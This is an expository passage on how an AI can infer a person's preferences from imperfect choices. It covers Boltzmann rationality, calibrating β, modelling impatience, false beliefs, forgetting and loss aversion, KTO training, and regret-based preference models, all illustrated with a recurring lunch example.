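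A negative β would fit this person's choices, since with β = −0.69 the true rewards predict doughnuts on eight days in ten. Jeon and colleagues call such a person anti-rational, because the person tends to choose whatever is worse for them. But reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so this is another form of the reversed explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Researchers exclude it by requiring β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people generally choose better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for a person's choices as a whole, but this person chooses worse than chance at lunch.

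The choice of β affects how quickly the AI becomes confident. Suppose it is deciding between a gap of +1.39 and a gap of −1.39, and assumes β = 1. Each doughnut lunch favours the first by a factor of four, and each café lunch favours the second by the same factor. Eight doughnut lunches and two café lunches therefore favour the first by 4⁶, or about 4,000 to one. Twenty lunches in the same proportion favour it by about 17 million to one. If the AI assumes β = 0.1, the first ten lunches favour it by only 2.3 to one. The AI still leans towards the wrong answer, but other evidence could now outweigh the lunches.

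### Combining different kinds of feedback

That other evidence could be almost anything a person does. Jeon and colleagues show how to apply the Boltzmann model to such evidence by asking what else the person could have done and what each alternative would have meant for the AI's behaviour.

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two courses of action | Pick the other | The two courses of action |
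| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrate it in any other way | The demonstration and every alternative |
| Switches a robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there and carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Give any other instruction | The average reward of the behaviours that fit each instruction |
| Leaves a room in some state | Leave it in any other state | The average reward of the past behaviour that leads to each state |

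For example, if a carpet beside a paved path has no footprints on it, that suggests people have been avoiding it, so a robot should probably avoid it too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme to formalise six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. The main risk is that the AI may guess wrongly which alternatives a person was considering. If it wrongly assumes that the lunch-goer knew about a salad bar, it will infer that they dislike salad.

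To combine several pieces of feedback, the AI multiplies their probabilities. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, and the choice of these values can reverse the AI's conclusion. Suppose the lunch-goer once asks the AI to book the café. If the AI uses β = 0.1 for lunches and β = 1 for requests, the ten lunches favour doughnuts by 2.3 to one and the request favours the café by four to one. Together they favour the café by 1.7 to one. If both values were 1, the lunches would far outweigh the request. The AI therefore needs good grounds for trusting one kind of feedback more than another.

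### Measuring how reliable people are

Researchers have often left β out, which sets it to 1, or used one convenient value for every kind of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether β is worth measuring. Simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where each of four colours carried a reward. In a calibration phase, the AI knew the rewards and fitted β to the person's behaviour, using five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

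When the simulated people made many random errors, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low. The lunch example shows why. If walking on is worth 2 more than stopping, the probability of a single doughnut stop under the true rewards is 27% at β = 0.5, 12% at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 5, so an AI that assumes β = 5 will nearly rule out the true rewards after seeing one mistaken stop.

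Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it when its value is uncertain. They argue partly from a proof that if a person chooses optimally, the true reward function is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the AI assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the result does not hold in general, because a reward function with wider gaps between options can fit the same choices better. Their simulations do support the advice, since a low β made the estimated rewards less accurate but left the AI's behaviour about as good.

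*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, people with an extremal bias attended mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. An appendix reports regret for people who were both myopic and extremal, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is no better than acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an AI that knew the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart.

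A noise model can help even with errors that aren't random, probably because the same bias pushes a person towards different colours from different starting points, so its effects partly cancel, and a lower β makes the AI more cautious about the rest. The lunches don't vary in this way. If calibration showed that the lunch-goer usually takes the worse option whenever it is closer, the best-fitting non-negative β would be zero. The AI would then learn nothing from the lunches, which is still better than learning the wrong thing.

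An AI can also infer the wrong reward function when the Boltzmann model fits a person's behaviour well. For extremely myopic people, the model reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, but nearly every reward function fitted equally well, so the AI could not tell which was right. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the model cannot explain someone's behaviour when their reward is known, an AI cannot use it to recover the reward when it is unknown.

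Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult because the game ran at six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. Fitting β gave significantly better results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the AI could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Seven people is a very small sample, and they all played the same game.

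The value of β also affects which questions the AI should ask. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative at first and comparisons are better for fine-tuning, but they treated all feedback in that experiment as error-free. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative when people are unreliable. Someone giving a demonstration can go wrong in many ways, most of which reveal little about their values, while a comparison can offer just the two options that matter.

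The biggest obstacle to using this method outside a game is the calibration phase. Ghosal and colleagues could tell people what each colour was worth and ask them to act accordingly, but nobody can tell the lunch-goer how much to value lunch. An AI could measure the lunch-goer's β in a game and apply it to their choice of meals, but it would have to assume that they are equally reliable in both settings.

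### Letting β vary

Reliability varies from person to person, and from task to task for the same person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that researchers commonly give each annotator a separate β but keep it fixed across contexts. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) aims to estimate the rewards and every worker's β together, on a scale from −1 for adversarial answers, through 0 for random answers, to 1 for a perfect annotator. Disagreement between workers helps show who is unreliable, but a bias they all shared would make them look reliable. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) instead lets β depend on the situation, so a person can be careful in one situation and careless in another.

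Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each individual answer its own β. Their opening example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because the second group includes the first. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to act as a judge and estimate the probability D that an answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

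β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. In their main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An answer with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. In practice the formula keeps the answers that the judge trusts and discards most of the others.

Using different values of β for different choices can reverse a conclusion, which a single β cannot do. Suppose a judge gives each café lunch a β of 1 and each doughnut lunch a β of 0.1. The best-fitting reward is then about 1.3 higher for the café, even though the person chose doughnuts eight times in ten. But the result no longer models how anyone chooses, because with those rewards the formula gives the café a probability of 0.79 and doughnuts 0.47, which add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as weighting evidence by the judge's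 opinion of it.

### Testing the judge

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biased answers. The BRU dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to one correct answer and one biased answer. They simulated biased annotators instead of recruiting people, generating three labels in favor of the biased answer for every one in favor of the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model.

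| CogBias result | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original language model, before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β | About 1.8% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The fixed β values tested were 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and all failed about equally badly. This matches the doughnut calculation, because three biased labels in four imply a preference for the biased answer at any positive β. The judge's version still reached 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one, and 82.7% with equal numbers of each. It also had almost no effect on an unrelated test of truthfulness. On the smaller BRU dataset, it scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. But guessing between two answers would score about 50%, and with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant.

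The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases where it was more than 85% accurate, the method improved on the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a poor judge did not make things worse, but the models trained with a fixed β were already getting almost everything wrong, so they had little room to get worse.

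On CogBias, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones. The amount of labelling is modest, but someone has to know the right answers and sort the questions by the bias they test.

### The judge's idea of bias

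Deciding which answers are biased requires a normative assumption, and nearly all the useful information in this method comes from that assumption. Horter and colleagues tried a version on the BRU dataset that lowered β for questions likely to provoke bias, whichever answer the person gave. It scored 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. A version that used only the chosen answer scored 54.6%. Identifying when people are unreliable was therefore not enough, and the judge had to decide which answer was the mistake.

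Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that although mental shortcuts help people decide quickly, a language model should not simply inherit them, because its users may accept its answers with little question.

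This is a good answer for the Linda puzzle, where the mistake is a matter of logic and most people would accept the correction. It is less convincing for tastes and plans. A judge assessing the lunches would have to decide whether the doughnuts were a lapse or a treat. Experiments showing that people often abandon their plans when a temptation is close cannot establish whether this person should have kept to the plan.

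## Modelling particular biases: impatience, false beliefs, limited planning and loss aversion

Lowering β makes an AI trust a person's choices less, but gives it no information about which way those choices went wrong. An AI with a model of a particular bias can do better, because it can estimate what the person would have chosen without that bias. The designer writes a planner that includes a parameter for the bias, such as how steeply the person discounts the future, and the AI estimates that parameter and the reward function together.

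Evans and colleagues describe each possible person by five things: how much each outcome is worth to them, what they believe at the start, how strongly they discount the future, how random their choices are, and what type of planner they are. If θ stands for one complete description, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

For each θ, the program simulates the person and calculates how likely they would be to take the observed actions. It multiplies this by the prior probability of θ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To find the probability that the person prefers the café, it adds the rescaled results for every θ in which the café is worth more. To add another bias, the designer changes only the simulated person.

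Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the designer has left out, by assumption, the planners that ignore or reverse the reward function. The starting probabilities P(θ) are a further assumption, and Evans and colleagues made every value within certain bounds equally likely. But each assumption now concerns one familiar bias, and the designer can sometimes tell from behaviour which bias a person has.

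### Impatience

The usual model of impatience is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). A larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose the lunch-goer has k = 1 and starts three steps from the doughnut shop and four from the café. The doughnuts are worth 6 and the café meal 10, and we ignore the effort of walking.

| | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
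| From the start | 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10/(1 + 4) = 2 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 6/(1 + 0) = 6 | 10/(1 + 1) = 5 |

The person sets out for the café but stops for doughnuts. With these numbers, their preference switches half a step before the doughnut shop, so they intend to eat at the café for most of the walk. The discount factor in a standard decision process cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the café is worth more than the doughnuts both at the start (6.56 to 4.37) and at the doughnut shop's door (9 to 6).

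What the person does depends on both the discount curve and whether they foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues model two types of planner. A naive planner assumes that their later self will weigh the options as they do now, so they take the short route past the doughnut shop and give in. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that they would give in on that route. If a detour avoids the shop and reaches the café at step 5, it is worth 10/6 = 1.67 from the start, which beats the doughnuts' 1.5, so they take it. If the detour takes until step 6, it is worth only 1.43, so they knowingly choose the doughnuts.

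Behaviour like this limits what the person's values could be. With k = 1 and doughnuts worth 6, a naive planner sets out for the café only if it is worth more than 7.5, and stops for doughnuts only if the café is worth less than 12. The café's value must therefore lie between 7.5 and 12. With k = 0.1, the range is only about 6.5 to 6.6, and with k = 3, it is 7.8 to 24. An AI that doesn't know k therefore cannot tell someone who slightly prefers the café and is slightly impatient from someone who much prefers it and is very impatient. It can still conclude that both prefer the café, provided it is right about the kind of planner.

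### Testing the inferences against people's

Evans and colleagues tested their method on a small map with two branches of the same doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each restaurant gave one reward on arrival and another a step later, which let the model represent food that is especially tempting when it is close. In one episode, a character walked towards the café, passed near the second doughnut shop and went in. The first branch was closer to the starting point, so someone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone there. The model inferred that the character was either a naive planner or extremely erratic. In another episode, the character took a longer route to the café, as a sophisticated planner would.

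The experiments tested whether people explain these routes in the same way. In the first, 120 people were told that the character knew the area and were shown two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of one of the routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the short route and to avoiding temptation for the long one. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety or liking a long walk.

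In the second experiment, people saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the character knew the area. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the short route and 40 to explain the long one in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. The model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. Both now favoured mistaken beliefs ("He did not know there was a closer location") and plain preferences over temptation. The model did so because temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of values, like the 7.5 to 12 above, while liking the second doughnut shop better than the first explains it for a much wider range.

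In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches for which the model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of them said the character did. Evans and colleagues report a margin of seven percentage points either way, but the usual formula for a sample of 50 gives about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. The 54% also can't be compared directly with the model's 59%, because it measures how many people chose the café rather than how confident they were. If all 50 had been 59% sure of the café and had named the likelier answer, all of them would have chosen it.

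These experiments support the claim that the model's inferences about temptation and ignorance are much like people's. They don't show that it recovers anyone's values, because the characters were drawings and success was judged against other people's opinions. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

To tell impatience from a real taste for doughnuts, an AI needs to see the same person choose both in advance and when the doughnuts are close at hand. Someone who prefers doughnuts will order them a day ahead and walk to the nearest shop. An impatient person orders the café meal in advance but chooses the doughnut when it is close, and one who foresees the temptation may even pay to avoid it. But this reversal only shows that the person weighs the options differently at different times. The model treats the undiscounted values as the real ones, which is a normative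 assumption. Someone who plans a sensible lunch every morning and enjoys a doughnut every noon might reasonably object to it.

### False beliefs

To model ignorance, Evans and colleagues give the simulated person a probability for each way the world might be. The person updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when they see something new, and chooses whatever is best given what they believe. Suppose the lunch-goer thinks there is a probability q of getting a table at the café, and will go hungry if there isn't one. They go to the café only if its expected value, 10q, is greater than the 6 they get from doughnuts, so they choose doughnuts whenever q is below 0.6. A person who values the café meal at 10 and thinks there is a 50% chance of a table makes the same choice as one who is sure of a table and values the meal at 5. From this choice, the AI can therefore learn about the product of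 value and belief, but not about either separately.

A fuller record of behaviour can separate them. On Evans and colleagues' map, the character who took the long way round to the café also passed close to the noodle shop, which was closed. The route suggests that the character likes noodles if they probably believed the shop was open. If they knew it was closed, we can't infer anything about noodles from the route, because they would have walked the same way however much they liked them.

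The clearest evidence is how the person responds to a correction. Suppose someone tells the lunch-goer that the café has free tables. If the lunch-goer starts going there, a false belief was keeping them away. If they keep eating doughnuts, either they prefer doughnuts or they didn't believe what they heard.

### Forgetting

A person can also hold false beliefs because they have forgotten what they once knew. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who make the best decisions they can with a faulty memory. Their everyday example is someone searching for a misplaced phone in places that seem to make no sense.

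The simulated person navigates a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T has the reward, so they must look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, they forget each remembered sighting with probability θ. (Zhu and colleagues use θ for this one number rather than for a whole description of the person.) The person forms beliefs from the sightings they still remember and chooses the best action, taking into account that they may forget more.

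This produces behaviour that would look strange to an observer who assumed the person had a perfect memory. With θ = 0, the person looks once and walks straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, they look several times before leaving, because a single sighting has only a 22% chance of lasting three more steps, but there is a 52% chance that at least one of three separate sightings lasts that long. With θ = 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check. With θ = 1, they guess without looking.

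The AI watches the person's actions and has to infer θ, but what they remember at any moment is hidden from it. Considering every possible history of remembering and forgetting would take far too long. Zhu and colleagues instead use a nested particle filter, which works with a limited number of guesses:

- The program starts with a set of candidate values of θ, and for each one it keeps a collection of guesses about what the person currently remembers.
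- At each step, it makes every guessed memory decay at the rate its θ specifies, then calculates what a person with that memory would believe.
- It raises the weight of the guesses that made the person's latest action likely and lowers the weight of the others.
- A candidate θ gains weight when its guessed memories explain the actions better than those of its rivals.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated people with 11 different values of θ. The average error in the estimate of θ had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the program could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time, because the two values produce similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It mostly left people with good memories alone, gave more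 reminders and directions to moderately forgetful people, and relied more on directions for people who would forget a reminder at once.

These are good results under favourable conditions. The simulated people forgot in exactly the way the AI assumed, and the AI knew both the maze and the reward, so it inferred only a limit on memory, not what people valued. If the reward were also unknown, a trip back to the bottom room could mean that the person had forgotten the object or that they liked the room. Reminding them of the object would help to distinguish these, since someone who had only forgotten it would no longer have a reason to go back.

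### People who are still learning what they like

Someone can know all the facts about their options and still not know which they will enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. An AI that treats every early choice as informed will misjudge their taste.

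Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can learn about two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose average technical regret per choice approaches zero over time. The AI can predict the best option for such a person just by assuming that their latest choice was right. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret is at most f(T) after T choices, the total regret of these predictions is at most 1 + f(T).

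The AI cannot in general learn how much a no-regret learner values anything else. In the proof, a person picks the same option every time. They have no regret whether the other options are worthless or just as good. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so the AI would not know what to suggest if the thrillers ran out.

The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann model, but with estimated rewards that get closer to the true ones over time. This person never entirely stops choosing the less enjoyable options, so the AI can infer how much they like each option from how often they choose it. Suppose they have watched 70 thrillers, 20 dramas and 10 comedies. With β = 1, the AI estimates that a thriller is worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 more than a drama, and a drama ln(20/10) = 0.69 more than a comedy. The person's early experiments distort these estimates, but the AI's average error approaches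 zero as long as the person learns quickly enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often. The guarantee is weak when the person hardly ever picks some option, so the AI learns least about the worse options from people who almost always choose the best one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these theorems but did not test them on people. The theorems assume that the AI knows β and that the learner eventually learns correctly what they like. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, confirmation bias left some users stuck on a worse option, which would violate the second assumption. To tell exploration from a real taste for variety, an AI should look at how choices change over time. Someone who is exploring narrows their choices as they learn, while someone who likes variety keeps varying them.

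### Planning only so far ahead

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. The simplest model limits the number of steps the planner considers. If V_h(s) is the value that a person sees in situation s when they look h steps ahead, then

V_h(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ V_{h−1}(next situation)], with V_0 = 0

where γ is the discount factor. Take the original lunch example, with a walking cost of 1 and γ = 0.9. At the door of the doughnut shop, a person who looks one step ahead compares 6 for doughnuts with −1 for walking. They stop, however good the café is. A person who looks two steps ahead compares 6 with 8 and walks on. If the AI knows that someone looks only one step ahead, a stop for doughnuts tells it nothing about how much they value the café, because the café never entered into the decision.

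A fixed limit is a crude assumption, since people think harder about a mortgage than about lunch. An alternative is to subtract a penalty c for each extra step of planning and let the person choose how far ahead to look. Looking a second step ahead improves the lunch by 2, so it is worthwhile only if c is less than 2. If the café meal were worth 20, the improvement would be 11, and more people would look that far ahead. This version also needs an assumption about how people guess what further thought would gain them before they have done it. Zhu and colleagues credit Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) with a related explanation of irrational behaviour, a limit on the "inference budget".

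The evidence for limited planning is that a person chooses better when planning is easier or matters more. Someone who stops for doughnuts only when they are in a hurry, or when little is at stake, is probably not expressing a settled preference.

### Telling these explanations apart

An AI that is unsure why the lunch-goer eats doughnuts could try three harmless interventions. It could tell them that the café has free tables, remind them at the door of the doughnut shop that the café is only a step further on, or let them order lunch the night before. The explanations predict different results:

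| Explanation | Told about free tables | Reminded at the door | Orders the night before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | Doughnuts | Doughnuts | Doughnuts |
| Impatient | Doughnuts | Doughnuts | Café |
| Thinks the café is full | Café | Doughnuts | Doughnuts |
| Plans one step ahead | Doughnuts | Café | Café |

No two rows are the same, so in principle three lunches would be enough to tell the explanations apart. But a person can be impatient and misinformed at once, and someone who orders the café meal the night before may only be trying to look sensible. If the AI adds parameters to cover such cases, it has more ways to explain the same lunches, so it needs more varied observations to reach a conclusion.

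### Loss aversion

The biases so far concern time and knowledge, but people also depart from expected utility when they know the odds exactly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, such as what they already have. The value of a change z is

v(z) = z^α for a gain, and v(z) = −λ(−z)^α for a loss

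The exponent α makes each extra unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient λ makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that puts λ at about 1.96. With λ = 2.25, and leaving aside any distortion of the odds, a person would risk losing 10 on a coin flip only if they could win about 25. With λ = 1.96, they would need about 21.

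People also distort the odds. Prospect theory replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is now a measure of distortion rather than a discount factor. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, give typical values of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These values raise small probabilities and lower large ones. A 20% chance of a gain counts as 26%, and an 80% chance of a loss counts as 67%.

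The following gamble comes from a robot experiment by Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. A person can build a stable tower of cups for a certain 20 points, or an unstable one that brings 105 points but collapses 80% of the time and then brings nothing. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average, so it is very slightly better. If the person's reference point is zero, both towers can only bring gains:

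- Stable tower: 20^0.88 = 14.0
- Unstable tower: 0.26 × 105^0.88 = 15.7

A typical person should therefore choose the unstable tower. But suppose they think of the certain 20 points as already theirs. The stable tower is then worth zero, and the unstable one offers a 20% chance of gaining 85 and an 80% chance of losing 20:

0.26 × 85^0.88 − 2.25 × 0.67 × 20^0.88 = 13.0 − 21.0 = −8.0

Now they should choose the stable tower, even if λ is 1.96. The prediction depends on the reference point, which nobody can observe directly. Waldner and colleagues note that this point could come from past rewards or from expectations.

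### A robot that expects caution

When Kwon and colleagues ran the experiment in person, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, even though it had the lower expected reward. The Boltzmann model cannot reproduce this, because it always makes the option with the higher expected reward at least as likely as the other. Prospect theory can, but its typical parameters would have predicted the wrong tower. The value curve had to bend more sharply, or the model had to exaggerate small chances less. Loss aversion plays no part in this explanation, because the formulas count points from zero. The same choices therefore fit both a person who is loss-averse about points they feel they own and a person who has little use for extra points. Anticipated regret would also explain them.

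In the experiment, a robot arm helped ten people build the tower and predicted which cup each person would reach for. When it used the Boltzmann model, it predicted that people would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the same cup as the person. When it used prospect theory, it stayed out of the person's way. People finished faster with prospect theory and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant.

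An earlier online study asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late, for which they would also be fined. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating had the better expected reward. The two models fitted equally well when stopping was the best choice, but prospect theory fitted much better when it wasn't. This comparison is somewhat biased towards prospect theory, because Kwon and colleagues tested the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which helps the model with more parameters. The in-person study is stronger evidence because the robot had to act on its predictions.

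Neither study shows that the cautious choices were mistakes. Choosing the stable tower meant giving up one point on average, which people may have thought worthwhile to avoid watching their work fall down. Drivers may stop at lights because they care about safety or the law, which the fines do not reflect. Kwon and colleagues found that people chose the best option in 93% of trials when the expected rewards were far apart, so they were evidently paying attention to the rewards. But the robot had to be given those rewards in advance. It used the model to predict people's actions and adapt to them, not to infer what they valued.

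An AI can separate loss aversion from a real dislike of an outcome by describing the same outcomes in different ways. Suppose someone rejects a gamble when told they already have 20 points, but accepts it when the same outcomes are described as starting from zero. The final numbers of points are the same in both cases, so they cannot fully explain the choice. Knowing how losses feel also helps the AI judge whether loss aversion is a mistake. If losing 20 points hurts twice as much as winning 20 pleases, a person who gives losses double weight is forecasting their feelings correctly. Marks and Vollberg report that the evidence for loss aversion in feelings is mixed and weaker than in choices, and that people in one experiment rated equal gains and losses as about equally intense. That suggests at least some loss aversion is a mistake, though people may have good reasons to avoid losses other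 than how losses feel.

An AI should not settle this question by looking at its own choices. When Marks and Vollberg gave gambles to nine language models, the estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below the estimates for humans.

### Building the curve into training

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prospect theory to train language models. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, such as a thumbs up or down, whereas RLHF usually uses comparisons between two answers.

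The method has no separate reward model. It measures an answer's implied reward r by how much more probable training has made that answer:

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the original overall. The value of an answer is then

- λ_D × S(b(r − z₀)) if the label is good
- λ_U × S(b(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad

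where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to make the total value as high as possible, so good answers become more probable and bad ones less so. The number b (β in the original, but unrelated to the rationality parameter) controls how quickly the curve flattens. With b = 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 above the reference point affects training about 40 times less than one at the reference point. The method therefore pays little attention to answers that the model has already learned. It also ignores labels that conflict strongly with everything else, which helps if they are errors but not if they are correct and merely hard to learn.

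Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers. KTO did as well as DPO or better for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, KTO scored 53.5% on a set of maths problems, while DPO scored 40.0%. KTO also matched or beat DPO when they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. Removing the reference point lowered the maths score by four points, and replacing the curve with a straight line lowered the score on a reasoning test from 52.6% to 6.1%.

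These results show that the curve's shape is useful for training, but not that it matches how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the curve for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for language. They left out probability distortion because people never see the odds of a language model's possible answers. By default they set λ_D and λ_U to 1, which means no loss aversion. After correcting for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, they found that it was usually best to give good answers the same weight as bad ones or up to 50% more, whereas loss aversion would give bad answers more weight. They suggest weighting bad answers more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, apply a similar curve to control tasks with labels for safe and unsafe behaviour,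 and the designer sets the balance between the two. In both cases the weights are chosen to suit what the designer wants from the system, and nobody has measured them in the people who supply the labels.

Evans and colleagues estimate a person's bias to remove it and find out what the person wants, whereas KTO assumes that people value answers along a biased curve and trains the model to score well on that curve. Suppose 60 people out of 100 like a blunt but accurate answer and 40 dislike it. With equal weights, training makes the answer more common. If the designer copied human loss aversion and set λ_U to 2.25, the 40 dislikes would count as 90 and training would suppress the answer. Equal weights don't correct people's mistakes, however, because training then follows the majority. If three labels in four favoured a biased answer, as in Horter and colleagues' experiments, KTO would train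 the model to give that answer.

Correcting the labels would require evidence about each person's reference point. Comparisons between answers to the same question cannot provide it, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward can turn losses into gains without changing the comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect people to judge an answer partly against others they have rated recently. A designer could test this by showing the same answer to some people after several excellent answers and to others after several poor ones. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would then come from the earlier answers.

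## Comparing two courses of action: summed reward or distance from the best choice

When an AI asks someone which of two short segments of behaviour is better, it has to assume both what the person is judging and how reliably they judge it. Knox and colleagues compare two scenes of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the scene ends just before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. If we count only what happens within each scene, the first is better because it contains no damage. But most people would probably choose the second because the car is now safe. An AI that assumes the wrong kind of judgement will misread these answers even if the person never makes a mistake.

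### The two models

The usual model in RLHF assumes that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. Putting this into the Boltzmann formula, with β set to 1, gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(partial return of A − partial return of B)))

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible choices. Let V\*(s) be the total reward available from state s to someone who acts optimally from then on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total for someone who takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The technical regret of a segment is then

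regret = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

This is zero if every action in the segment is optimal, and positive otherwise. The preference formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

If each action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

A person who judges by technical regret considers both the rewards in the segment and how much the person's prospects improve or worsen by its end.

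Knox and colleagues' main example is a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the traveller reaches a goal. In one segment, the traveller takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away from it. The table assumes that the goal is five steps away at the start, but the distance doesn't affect the result.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
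| Best possible total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible total from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Technical regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Since the partial returns are equal, the first model predicts that people will choose each segment 50% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the steps towards the goal 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

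The two models make the same predictions when both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck. An AI could therefore avoid the problem by showing people the whole of a task, such as lunch, instead of segments from it. This isn't practical for long tasks such as a game of chess. The only reward in chess comes at the end, so any two segments from the middle of a game have the same partial return.

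### Good decisions and good luck

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. Buyers lose $1 on average, so buying a ticket has a technical regret of 1 whether or not it wins.

| | Partial return | Technical regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | 999,998 | 1 |
| Doesn't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 1 |

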